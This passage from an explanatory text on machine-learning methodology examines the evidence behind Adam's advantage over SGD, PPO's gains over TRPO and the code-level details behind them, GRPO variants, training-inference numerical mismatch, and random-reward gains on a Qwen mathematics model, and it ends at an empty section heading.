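Kunstner and Bach (2025) made the theory more precise in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, which analyses a linear model that predicts each word from the one before. They assume a vocabulary of *d* words that follows Zipf's law, so the *k*th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*. The number of steps needed to reach a small error then grows almost in proportion to *d* for gradient descent but with √*d* for sign descent, which makes sign descent roughly 100 times faster at common vocabulary sizes. If frequencies fall off faster than 1/*k*, vocabulary size no longer slows gradient descent, and sign descent scales worse than gradient descent.

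### Small batches revisited

Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, looked for settings where SGD does well, unlike most of these studies, which looked for ones where it does badly. They trained a transformer with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimizers. The table gives perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on held-out text, so lower is better.

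| Batch size | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.77 | 30.76 |
| 256 | 28.20 | 33.08 |
| 1,024 | 29.36 | 65.94 |

The gap between Adam and SGD is smallest at batch size 64, where the gradients are noisiest, which is the opposite of what the noise explanation predicts. The small-batch runs also took 16 times as many steps as the large-batch ones, but the gap still grew with batch size when Srećković and colleagues held the number of steps fixed. They say SGD can match Adam with small batches, though its perplexity in the table is still 7% higher. SGD finished ahead of Adam in longer runs, with 410 million weights at batch size 8 and a billion weights at batch size 16.

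That lead may come partly from Adam's settings. Srećković and colleagues kept β₂ at 0.95 throughout, so the weight of each squared gradient in Adam's running average halved about every 14 steps. With small batches, 14 steps cover very few examples. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, recommend changing β₂ with the batch size so that the average always covers the same amount of text. Under this rule, a β₂ of 0.95 at batch size 512 becomes 0.9999 at batch size 1. With this rule and a tuned learning rate, Adam at batch size 1 did as well as at 512 on a model with 124 million weights, while SGD without momentum did slightly worse. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, SGD matched Adam at batch size 512, but that Adam baseline used untuned published defaults, and Adam at batch size 1 beat it. Small batches clearly shrink the gap between Adam and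 SGD, but the evidence that SGD overtakes a well-tuned Adam on text is weaker.

Batch size may matter because it affects how often sign descent moves a weight in the right direction. Suppose the true gradient for some weight is 0.1 and the noise from a single example is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A batch of one gives the correct sign 54% of the time, so wrong moves cancel most of the right ones, and the average move is 8% of a full step. A batch of 100 cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1. The sign is then correct 84% of the time, and the average move is 68% of a full step. SGD's average move is 0.1 times the learning rate in both cases. Srećković and colleagues use a theorem of this kind to explain why larger batches speed up sign descent, and probably Adam, while SGD's early progress depends on the number of steps. They also swapped the step directions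 and lengths of Adam and SGD at batch size 1,024. Adam's direction with SGD's length trained about as well as Adam, and SGD's direction with Adam's length did about as badly as SGD.

These tests partly support the rare-word explanation. Words are just as unevenly distributed in small batches as in large ones, but SGD had particular trouble with rare words only at batch size 1,024. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (2026), Zhang, Islamov and colleagues trained a transformer on the human genome, where the four main symbols, out of five, are about equally common. SGD still ended with a loss about 11% higher than Adam's. They also repeated the experiment with a vision transformer on imbalanced ImageNet classes. The loss gap was 0.183 with the original recipe. A newer recipe, with clipping, a different activation function and a different first layer, reduced it to 0.012 on equally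 imbalanced classes.

On ordinary text, however, using Adam only for the output layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary, removed 69% of the gap between SGD and Adam. This fits the rare-word explanation well. The architecture also matters. On a large image dataset, SGD's loss was 13% lower than Adam's for ResNet-50, but 12% higher after three changes taken from a newer design.

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains the gap, and that SGD tends to do better below some batch size and Adam above it, with the crossover depending on the data and the architecture. Their mathematical model also allows either optimizer to do better at every batch size, and they found an example of each case. The only pattern the model excludes is Adam doing better with small batches and SGD with large ones.

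### How to test a mechanism

An ordinary ablation would have settled none of this. Replacing Adam with SGD measures the gap that every explanation sets out to explain. Removing only the division by √*v* is no better, because that division limits outliers, evens out step sizes and speeds up rare words all at once. A test of mechanism has to separate these effects. The experiments on Adam suggest five steps:

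1. Define the intermediate quantity, meaning whatever the technique is supposed to change on the way to a better score, and measure it. Here it was the distance between a batch's gradient and the full gradient. Internal covariate shift had no definition this clear.
2. Before running anything, write down the result that would refute the claim. For the noise explanation, it was a gap that stays as large in full-batch training.
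3. Change the quantity while keeping the technique. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues kept Adam and removed the noise, much as Santurkar and colleagues kept batch normalization and added noise after it. If the benefit survives when the supposed cause is gone, the benefit must have another source.
4. Produce the quantity by other means, without the technique. Clipping the whole gradient protects SGD from outliers, and on BERT it recovered only part of Adam's advantage. Sign descent gives every weight an equal step without Adam's averages, and with full batches it recovered most of it.
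5. Find a case where a rival explanation predicts something different. As batches grow, the noise explanation predicts a shrinking gap and the sign explanation a growing one. A result that both predict, such as Adam's win on BERT at one batch size, can't decide between them.

A claim can pass the third step and fail the fourth, or the reverse. The claim that imbalance can produce a gap passes the fourth step because of the results on the barcoded digits. But there is also a gap on the genome data, which has no imbalance, so imbalance is one cause among several.

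A failed prediction doesn't always refute the explanation, because the prediction also depends on other assumptions. The prediction that the gap will disappear in full-batch training follows from the noise explanation only if full batches remove the noise, both optimizers have good learning rates, and the runs are long enough to compare. If any of these assumptions is false, the gap could remain even if noise caused it. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues checked several of them. For example, dropout still added randomness to two of their transformers in full-batch training, so they switched it off and retuned the learning rates. Gradient descent still did worse than Adam, and sign descent still closed most of the gap.

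Sometimes the auxiliary assumption is wrong. A 2024 paper by Lechao Xiao, which fixed β₂ at 0.95, reported that small batches train language models worse than medium-sized ones. Marek and colleagues repeated the experiment, changed β₂ according to their rule, and found that batches of 16 and 32 did as well as batches of 128 and 256. Anyone whose explanation fails a test can blame an auxiliary assumption, but this defence is convincing only if they name the assumption, correct it and run the test again.

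## PPO, TRPO and the implementation details behind reinforcement-learning gains

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of the best-known algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. PPO outscored an older algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), and most people credited its clipped objective. But the PPO code also contained nine smaller changes that the TRPO code lacked. When researchers tested the clipping and the smaller changes separately, the smaller changes accounted for most of the gain. The same problem has since appeared in language-model training, where one of the overlooked details was the number format.

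### From policy gradients to clipping

A policy is a network that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a simulated robot, the situation *s* is the position and speed of its joints, and the action *a* is a set of forces. The training script lets the policy act for a while and then makes the actions that turned out well more likely. It does this by following the policy gradient, the average over all the recorded steps of

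Â · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy assigned to action *a* in state *s*. The advantage Â measures how much better the outcome was than a second network, the value network, had predicted. Collecting experience is slow, which is a reason to take many gradient steps on the same batch. But the batch came from the old policy, and after a few steps the new policy may behave so differently that the batch is little help in improving it. An update that is too large can make the policy so bad that the data it collects next is useless.

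TRPO, from 2015, limits how far the policy can move in one update. Let *r* be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. TRPO maximizes the average of *r*Â while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much they differ, below a limit δ. The policies within this limit form the trust region. Enforcing the limit takes a lot of computation at every update.

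Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the limit with an objective that ordinary gradient steps can handle:

min( *r*Â, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range, and ε is usually 0.2. Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.20 and its advantage is 2. If the update raises the probability to 0.22, *r* is 1.1 and the objective is 2.2. At 0.24, *r* is 1.2 and the objective is 2.4. At 0.30, *r* is 1.5 and the unclipped term is 3.0, but the clipped term is still 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, and the objective is the smaller of the two. The objective is flat from 0.24 upwards, so the gradient for this action is zero and no longer pushes the probability up. If the probability instead falls to 0.10, the unclipped term is 1.0 and the clipped term is 1.6. The objective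 is then 1.0, and its gradient still pushes the probability back up.

Schulman and colleagues compared several objectives on seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds each, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best version with a penalty on KL divergence averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39, lowered by one task on which it did far worse than a random policy. In a separate comparison, PPO beat TRPO and several other algorithms on almost all the tasks. The comparison of objectives is weaker evidence for clipping than it looks, because Schulman and colleagues searched only over ε and the penalty settings and kept the other hyperparameters the same, so they did not adjust the learning rate for the version without clipping. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation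 Learning* (2025) still gives the usual account, that clipping speeds up learning by making larger steps safe.

### Nine code-level optimizations

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, read the standard PPO code and listed what it did beyond the clipped objective. The group included Santurkar and Tsipras, who had earlier added noise after batch normalization. They called the extra changes code-level optimizations, because these appeared only in the code or in the paper's minor details:

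- Value clipping stops the value network from gaining by moving its predictions far from the previous ones.
- Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running sum of rewards.
- Orthogonal initialization starts each layer's weights as an orthogonal matrix, with a scale that differs between layers.
- Learning-rate annealing lowers Adam's learning rate during training.
- Reward clipping cuts off rewards outside a range such as −10 to 10.
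- Observation normalization rescales the robot's readings to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
- Observation clipping cuts off extreme readings.
- Tanh activations put an S-shaped function between the layers.
- Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds 0.5.

Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power for a full ablation of the first four implementation details: value clipping, reward scaling, the special initialization and learning-rate annealing. They trained PPO with all 16 combinations on two tasks, using five seeds and a range of learning rates for each combination, and kept the best learning rate. PPO reached its highest rewards only with reward scaling, annealing and the special initialization, but they don't claim that it also needed value clipping.

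### The crossed comparison

An ablation of PPO alone can't show why PPO beat TRPO, because the same optimizations might help TRPO just as much. Engstrom and colleagues therefore also tested PPO without the optimizations and TRPO with them. They trained at least 80 policies for each average below. The last row gives scores for PPO with the optimizations but without clipping.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
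|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with optimizations | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without optimizations | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| Effect of the algorithm (AAI) | 242 | 99 | 224 |
| Effect of the optimizations (ACLI) | 557 | 421 | 444 |

The last two rows measure how much the choice of algorithm and the code-level optimizations each affect performance. The "average algorithmic improvement" is the larger of the two differences between PPO and TRPO, one with the optimizations and one without. The "average code-level improvement" is the larger of the two differences that the optimizations make, one for each algorithm. The optimizations had a bigger effect than the choice of algorithm on all three tasks.

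Both measures are maximums, despite their names, and ignore the sign. On Humanoid, the "algorithmic improvement" of 224 is TRPO's lead over PPO when both had the optimizations. In the same column, the optimizations raised TRPO's score by 444 but PPO's by only 132.

The gap that people originally saw, between plain TRPO and full PPO, is a more informative starting point. On Walker2d that gap is 501. Adding the optimizations to TRPO gains 259, and then changing the algorithm gains 242. In the opposite order, changing the algorithm loses 56 and adding the optimizations gains 557. Each change's share of the gap depends on the order, as in case B of the invented example, but the optimizations account for more than half of the gap on every task and in either order. This supports the main conclusion of Engstrom and colleagues more firmly than their own two measures do.

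Unequal tuning weakens the comparison. PPO used the optimizations as set in the public code, while TRPO with optimizations was tuned by searching over which ones to use and how to use them. TRPO also received a new optimization, a limit on KL divergence that changes during training, because it has no policy learning rate to anneal. The wider search may explain part of TRPO's lead on Humanoid.

### What clipping did

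PPO without clipping did about as well as full PPO on Humanoid and slightly worse on Hopper. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that clipping isn't necessary for high performance and describe the difference between the two versions as small. These claims are too strong for Walker2d, where full PPO led by 425 points and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The version without clipping also had the wider search, so its lower score there is stronger evidence that clipping helps on that task.

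The tuned settings may explain why these results differ so much from the score of −0.39 in 2017. The best learning rates for the policy without clipping were four to eight times lower than those for full PPO. If the 2017 learning rate suited only the clipped version, clipping would have looked indispensable when it was partly making up for steps that were too large. The textbook account is therefore partly right. But the comparison is confounded, because other settings differed too, and full PPO lowers its learning rate during training.

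Clipping was supposed to work by keeping the new policy close to the old one, and Engstrom and colleagues measured whether it does. At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio equals 1, so clipping has no effect and nothing in the objective limits the length of the step. If that step raises a good action's ratio from 1 to 1.5, the gradient for that action becomes zero, so the objective stops pushing the ratio up but doesn't bring it back down. How far the policy moves therefore depends on the learning rate and the rest of the optimizer.

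On the Humanoid task, the largest ratio in the batch regularly exceeded the limit of 1 + ε, with or without the optimizations. That measure is strict, since one extreme action out of thousands is enough to break the limit. The average KL divergence stayed small in both versions, so the policies did stay close. But it rose throughout training in PPO without the optimizations, while in full PPO it peaked halfway through and then fell. Both versions used the same clipped objective, so the "auxiliary" changes were affecting how far the policy moved, which clipping was supposed to control.

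### Seeds, codebases and tuning

Researchers already had reason to distrust such comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on one robot task, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed enough to look like they came from two different algorithms. They also found that an algorithm's final reward depended heavily on whose code they ran. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that code-level optimizations may explain these differences.

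*What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2020) examined these choices on a far larger scale, varying more than 50 of them. Details such as how to initialize the policy and normalize its observations could matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Two years later, Shengyi Huang and colleagues published *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* to help people reproduce PPO's published scores. Some of the 37 apply only to particular uses, such as Atari games or robots, but anyone who implements PPO from the equations alone will miss most of them.

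More seeds would not have solved all of this. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained ten algorithms that learn policies from a fixed dataset, without further trial and error. They used up to 114 datasets and tried about 200 hyperparameter settings for most pairs of algorithm and dataset. In 92% of pairs, scores varied more between settings than between seeds. Tuning also reversed some rankings. Across 49 datasets, the algorithm IQL scored below another, BCQ, with published settings but above it after tuning. Among the best quarter of settings, however, scores varied about as much between seeds as between settings. Extra seeds therefore matter most once both systems being compared are well tuned, and running more seeds on a badly tuned baseline only gives a more precise estimate of its poor score.

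The choice of tasks can also change which algorithm ranks first. Omi and colleagues drew random sets of ten datasets from their suite of 57 robotics and navigation datasets, and in about a quarter of the sets, the top algorithm was different from the one on the full suite. Schulman and colleagues compared their objectives on seven tasks, and Engstrom and colleagues compared PPO with TRPO on three.

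### Tricks for training language models

Developers now use descendants of PPO to improve language models at mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checker marks each right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. The most common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), keeps PPO's clipped ratio for each token but drops the value network. It computes the advantage from the group of answers to one problem:

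Â = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Dozens of GRPO variants have followed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) sorts them by five places in which GRPO can be modified and describes each variant as GRPO with one or two of these changed. The variants come with conflicting advice. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that some papers normalize rewards within the group and others across the batch, and that one recommends dropping the standard deviation altogether.

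They tested the tricks one at a time in a single codebase, on models with 4 and 8 billion weights and on easy, medium and hard problems. Many of the tricks helped only in some settings. Dividing by the standard deviation hurt results on easy problems, where nearly every answer is right. If seven of eight answers are right, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.6, compared with −1 when half are right, so the easiest problems produce the most extreme updates. On hard problems the division made little difference. Averaging the loss over tokens rather than answers helped base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, but mostly did not help models that had been.

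Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 helped the instruction-trained models but did little for the base models, or even hurt them. Clipping occurred only about 0.3% of the time in the base models, so there was little clipping for a higher limit to change. Logging how often a component takes effect is an easy way to check any explanation of its benefit.

Liu and colleagues then combined two of the tricks with PPO's plain clipped loss and no value network. On the base models, the combination beat GRPO and DAPO, a popular variant with more parts. This gives reason to doubt that the extra parts are needed, but the published configuration lists a single seed, and every model came from the Qwen3 family. The choice of family matters because an older Qwen model improved at mathematics even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

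A result from a single seed can easily mislead. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) presents a GRPO variant that gives more credit to rare correct solutions, and reports three seeds on a competition mathematics test. In the main experiment, with seed 42, the variant got 8.6% of single answers right, compared with 7.6% for GRPO. With the other two seeds it was slightly behind, at 8.3% against 8.4% and 8.2% against 8.7%. But when each model had 256 attempts per problem, the variant solved more problems with every seed, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 percentage points. The extra seeds therefore removed the evidence for better single-answer accuracy, but strengthened the evidence that the variant solves more problems over many attempts, as the idea behind it predicts.

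Testing many variants calls for even stronger evidence. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 variants of DPO, a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, with five seeds each. The top variant beat DPO by 4.1 points on school mathematics (p = 0.013). That would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 for a single comparison, but with so many variants the threshold is 0.0026. For 12 of the 20, the final training loss was identical to the last byte across all five seeds, which is a reason to check what a seed changes before counting it as a repetition.

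### Rounding errors as a hidden cause

When language models are trained with reinforcement learning, rewards often rise for a while and then collapse. Developers proposed a series of algorithmic fixes. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced much of the problem to the number format.

Most systems use one program to generate the answers and another to compute the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In BF16, the usual format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16 also uses 16 bits but covers a narrower range in finer steps, and its next number after 1 is about 1.0010.

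PPO's clipping doesn't catch mismatches between the probabilities that the trainer and the answer-generating program give the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ratios. The update ratio, which clipping acts on, compares the trainer's new probability for a token with its old one. The mismatch ratio compares the trainer's old probability with the generating program's. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that during training of the model of that name, some tokens had a probability above 0.4 in one program and as little as 0.01 in the other. If the trainer gave a token 0.01 and the generating program gave it 0.4, the mismatch ratio would be 0.025, but the update ratio would start at 0.01/0.01 = 1, so clipping would leave the token alone.

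Qi and colleagues built a test on which a sound algorithm should score almost 100%. They kept 1,460 math problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one codebase and 84% in another, and then collapsed. Adding a correction for each token raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but didn't prevent the collapse. A correction for each answer kept training stable, but learning was slow and the score stopped at 95%. In FP16, a plain policy gradient with a standard correction reached 99%.

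With FP16, the differences between the algorithms almost disappeared. Their ranking in BF16 had therefore largely reflected how robust each one was to rounding errors, much as the comparison of TRPO with PPO had largely reflected the effects of nine other changes. The two codebases also gave different scores for the same algorithm, and Qi and colleagues first had to fix a bug in one of them. Engstrom and colleagues also had a bug in their first versions of PPO and TRPO, which a colleague found.

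Switching to FP16 could have helped for some reason other than reducing the mismatch. Qi and colleagues checked whether FP16 simply makes the model answer better, and the untrained model scored about the same in both formats. They also kept the trainer in BF16 and ran the program that generates answers in a 32-bit format. Training became stable, though generating answers took nearly three times as long. So the trainer can use BF16 as long as the two programs' results match closely enough.

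*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested the mismatch more directly. It introduced VeXact, a program for generating answers whose probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. When a 30-billion-parameter model was trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method without clipping, its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 with the standard program but climbed to 0.753 with VeXact. Everything else was the same, so the mismatch caused the collapse, whereas the noise explanation for Adam had failed this kind of test. In GRPO runs on a smaller model, VeXact stayed stable with three seeds, while the standard program failed even though GRPO uses clipping.

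Qi and colleagues call precision the root cause, which may go too far. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows during training, together with noisy gradients, rather than being a fixed rounding error. Its remedy, lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer, suppressed the mismatch and stabilized training. Qi and colleagues had also seen the mismatch grow before each collapse and suspected some bias in the optimization. The accounts are compatible if rounding starts the mismatch and large updates amplify it. In that case either remedy would work, and the success of one wouldn't rule out the cause targeted by the other.

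### Whether details are part of the method

A defender of PPO can reply that people use a complete implementation, and that reward scaling is as much a part of it as clipping. This is correct as a claim about performance. Full PPO beat plain TRPO on all three of Engstrom and colleagues' tasks, and someone who needs a walking robot may not care why it did better.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, make a more careful case for keeping details. They used over 400,000 GPU-hours to test choices for training language models, and fitted curves to estimate each version's eventual score. Adding 32-bit computation of the model's last layer to their baseline raised this ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing it from their finished recipe, on a model with 8 billion weights, hardly changed the ceiling, probably because the recipe's newer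 loss function already tolerates the numerical mismatch that the 32-bit format reduces. Either component seems to be enough alone, unlike in case B, where each needed the other, so a leave-one-out test makes both look useless.

Khatri and colleagues kept the 32-bit layer, and removing it did hurt performance on a larger model with a different architecture. They also kept the newer loss function, because the older one reached a similar ceiling more slowly and needed more careful tuning. They trained the full recipe three times and used the spread in the ceiling, about ±0.02, to decide which differences were real. Their argument justifies keeping a component as insurance, but not claiming that it produced the gain in a system where removing it changes nothing.

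The defender's reply also does not justify comparing a new method that has the details with an old one that lacks them. Most of PPO's optimizations work with any policy-gradient algorithm, and TRPO gained from them on every task. Improvements that can be moved to the older method should be added to the baseline before the comparison, while those that work only with the new method can fairly be counted as part of it. Annealing falls in between, since Engstrom and colleagues had to invent an equivalent for TRPO.

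Showing that clipping made PPO better would therefore have required a full list of the differences between the two programs, the crossed comparison, and separate tuning for the version without clipping. When equal tuning is impractical, researchers can at least tune the baseline more than the method they expect to win. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) did this when it compared GRPO with a simpler method that trains only on the model's correct answers. The simpler method got 27 tuning runs and GRPO got none, so poor tuning of the baseline can't explain a win for GRPO.

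Another useful ablation removes only the component credited with the gain. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) does this for VEPO, a GRPO variant with an added term to guide exploration. Across three seeds, each shared with a GRPO run, VEPO beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 percentage points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The control kept the added term and the tuning budget but removed the term's dependence on the probability the model assigned to each answer, which is the distinctive part of VEPO. It scored 1.2, 1.5 and 1.4 points below VEPO. That dependence therefore accounts for a little over 60% of the average gain, and the rest comes from other parts of the change.

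## Random rewards that improved a mathematics model

In 2025, researchers trained a language model on mathematics problems and assigned the rewards by coin flip. The model's score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Later work found a smaller gain from random rewards and disputed its cause. But it also showed that many published gains on the same model were weak evidence that the rewards being tested had caused them.

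### Rewards from a checker

GRPO and its variants are methods for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if its final result matches the known one and 0 otherwise. If 4 of 16 answers are right, GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. It applies each answer's advantage to every token in that answer, including the reasoning before the result.

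The checker does not evaluate the reasoning. According to the usual explanation, reasoning that leads to right answers still becomes more common, so the model learns to reason better. This claim about the mechanism depends on the rewards being correct.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced only the reward used in training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-weight model specialized for mathematics, for 300 steps. Before these steps, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

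| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in points | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the known answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | it matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| Incorrect | it matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | it puts any final answer in a box | 13.8 | 63.2% |

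Shao and colleagues ran the same rewards on nine other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with incorrect labels. Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, mostly showed no improvement or got worse with random and incorrect rewards, and OLMo2-7B improved clearly only with correct ones. Two recently published methods, one that trains on majority votes and one that trains on a single example, also worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on others. Random rewards produce most of the same improvement on the model used to develop both methods, so the gains reported there are weak evidence that the methods' own rewards were responsible.

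### A placebo for training

Training with a random reward is like giving a placebo in a drug trial. The problems, optimizer and number of steps are the same as in ordinary RLVR, but the reward carries no information about which answers are better. Comparing a trained model with an untrained one can't separate the effect of that information from the effects of the rest of training.

Random rewards produced 74% of the gain that correct rewards did. Attributing the remaining 7.7 points to correct rewards assumes that both kinds of training improve the model in the same way, which may be false.

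The random reward carries no information about the answer, so it is a cleaner placebo than the format and incorrect rewards, which carry some. A format reward teaches the model to put its answer where the checker can read it. Many incorrect labels are close to the right answer, Shao and colleagues suggest, so matching them takes mostly sound reasoning. Shao and colleagues also varied the probability of a random reward, and accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points even when only one answer in a thousand earned one. When no answer could earn a reward, the gradient was zero and the model didn't change, as expected.

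GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. With random rewards, if most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalized ones are too, so the effects should cancel on average. So the fact that most rewarded answers are correct doesn't seem to explain why random rewards improved the model.

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using such rewards as a routine control and testing on several model families. Anyone developing a new reward needs one more training run for the control.

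### Python that never runs

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It wrote the output itself, often accurately. Its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on the rest. Training with the random reward eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Across the rewards, 58% of the model's gain came from problems on which it had switched from words to code.

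These are correlations, so Shao and colleagues also tested the effect of prompting for code. When they made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had never used code on these problems, from 36.8% to 15.2%. This fits the failure of spurious rewards on Llama. They then combined the other rewards with a ban on code, so that an answer containing the word "python" earned nothing. With the ban, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward helped as much as before on MATH-500 and less on harder tests.

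So code can produce a gain of this kind, and the format reward seems to need it, but the incorrect reward must work partly through something else. One candidate is a drop in repetition, since the model often repeats itself at the end of an answer and training reduced this. The code explanation also covers only what changes in the model's answers, and doesn't explain how a random reward could favour code.

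### Whether clipping supplies the signal

Shao and colleagues attributed the improvement to GRPO's clipping. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability balance as long as it stays within the clipping range around its old value. Outside that range, clipping removes the pushes that would move the probability further away and keeps those that bring it back. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, using the usual limits of 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a range from 0.4 to 0.6 and can be pulled back from either side. A token at 0.85 has a range from 0.68 to 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1, so it can only be pulled upwards, from below 0.68. Likely tokens therefore become more likely, and a model that already favours code writes more of it.

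To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, and the random reward no longer gave a reliable gain. But the runs without clipping varied widely between seeds, and some reached high accuracy by chance. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract they revised in February 2026, they attribute the gain to clipping bias.

By then there was evidence against the clipping explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model on random rewards several times with clipping and several times without. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping also affected at most 0.2% of tokens. These repeated runs are better evidence than the paper's calculation that the clipping correction is at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped update. With random rewards, the unclipped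 updates tend to cancel over many steps, while a small bias in one direction adds up.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested for the bias in a toy problem with two equally good choices. GRPO drifted towards whichever choice was more likely at the start, while a plain policy gradient did not. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO with random rewards raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another, while two algorithms that stay closer to the true policy gradient left it roughly unchanged. The bias is therefore real, but there is little evidence that it reliably makes this model better at mathematics.

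Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models suffer less from random rewards. If *n* of *G* answers are correct, random rewards take away, on average,

*n*(*G* − *n*) / *G*

of the total advantage that the correct answers should have received (before dividing by the standard deviation). With 16 answers, that is 4 if half are correct but only 1.75 if 14 are. However, the same formula gives the total that correct rewards would have supplied. On average, random rewards destroy the whole signal for strong and weak models alike. The formula may explain why the scores of strong models fluctuate less during training, but not why they rise.

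*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested this account by removing differences in the answers. It trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, saved at different stages of the model's original training, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. Across 16 paired runs of 500 updates each, the two checkpoints got different results. The number of correct answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference, and what the model had already learned must also matter.

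### Problems the model had seen before

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had memorized the MATH-500 test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released after Qwen2.5, Qwen completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that its training data included MATH-500 problems.

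Wu and colleagues tested whether memorization explains the gains by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable, with at best small gains that faded on the longer problems, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that memorized answers, rather than mathematical ability, explain the success of random rewards on MATH-500.

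However, the new problems differ from MATH-500 in ways besides being new. They are long calculations with results such as 6490.42220471333, and Wu and colleagues had to replace the usual 0-or-1 reward for correct answers with a score for how close the answer was. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with these calculations, even if no problem had leaked.

Other results also suggest that contamination is only part of the cause. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) included logic tasks that the models were good at but showed no sign of having memorized, and concluded that such surprising gains don't require contamination. They seem to require a model that is already good at the task. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test, did not match the larger model's gains from random rewards, while a Llama model trained on answers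 from DeepSeek-R1 did improve. The Llama result doesn't exclude contamination, because the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 both showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) located layers that seem to switch Qwen from reasoning to recall. But it counted a problem as leaked if the model's answer went from wrong to right during training. An answer can also improve because the model started using code or stopped repeating itself, so selecting problems this way assumes part of the conclusion.

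### A starting score that was too low

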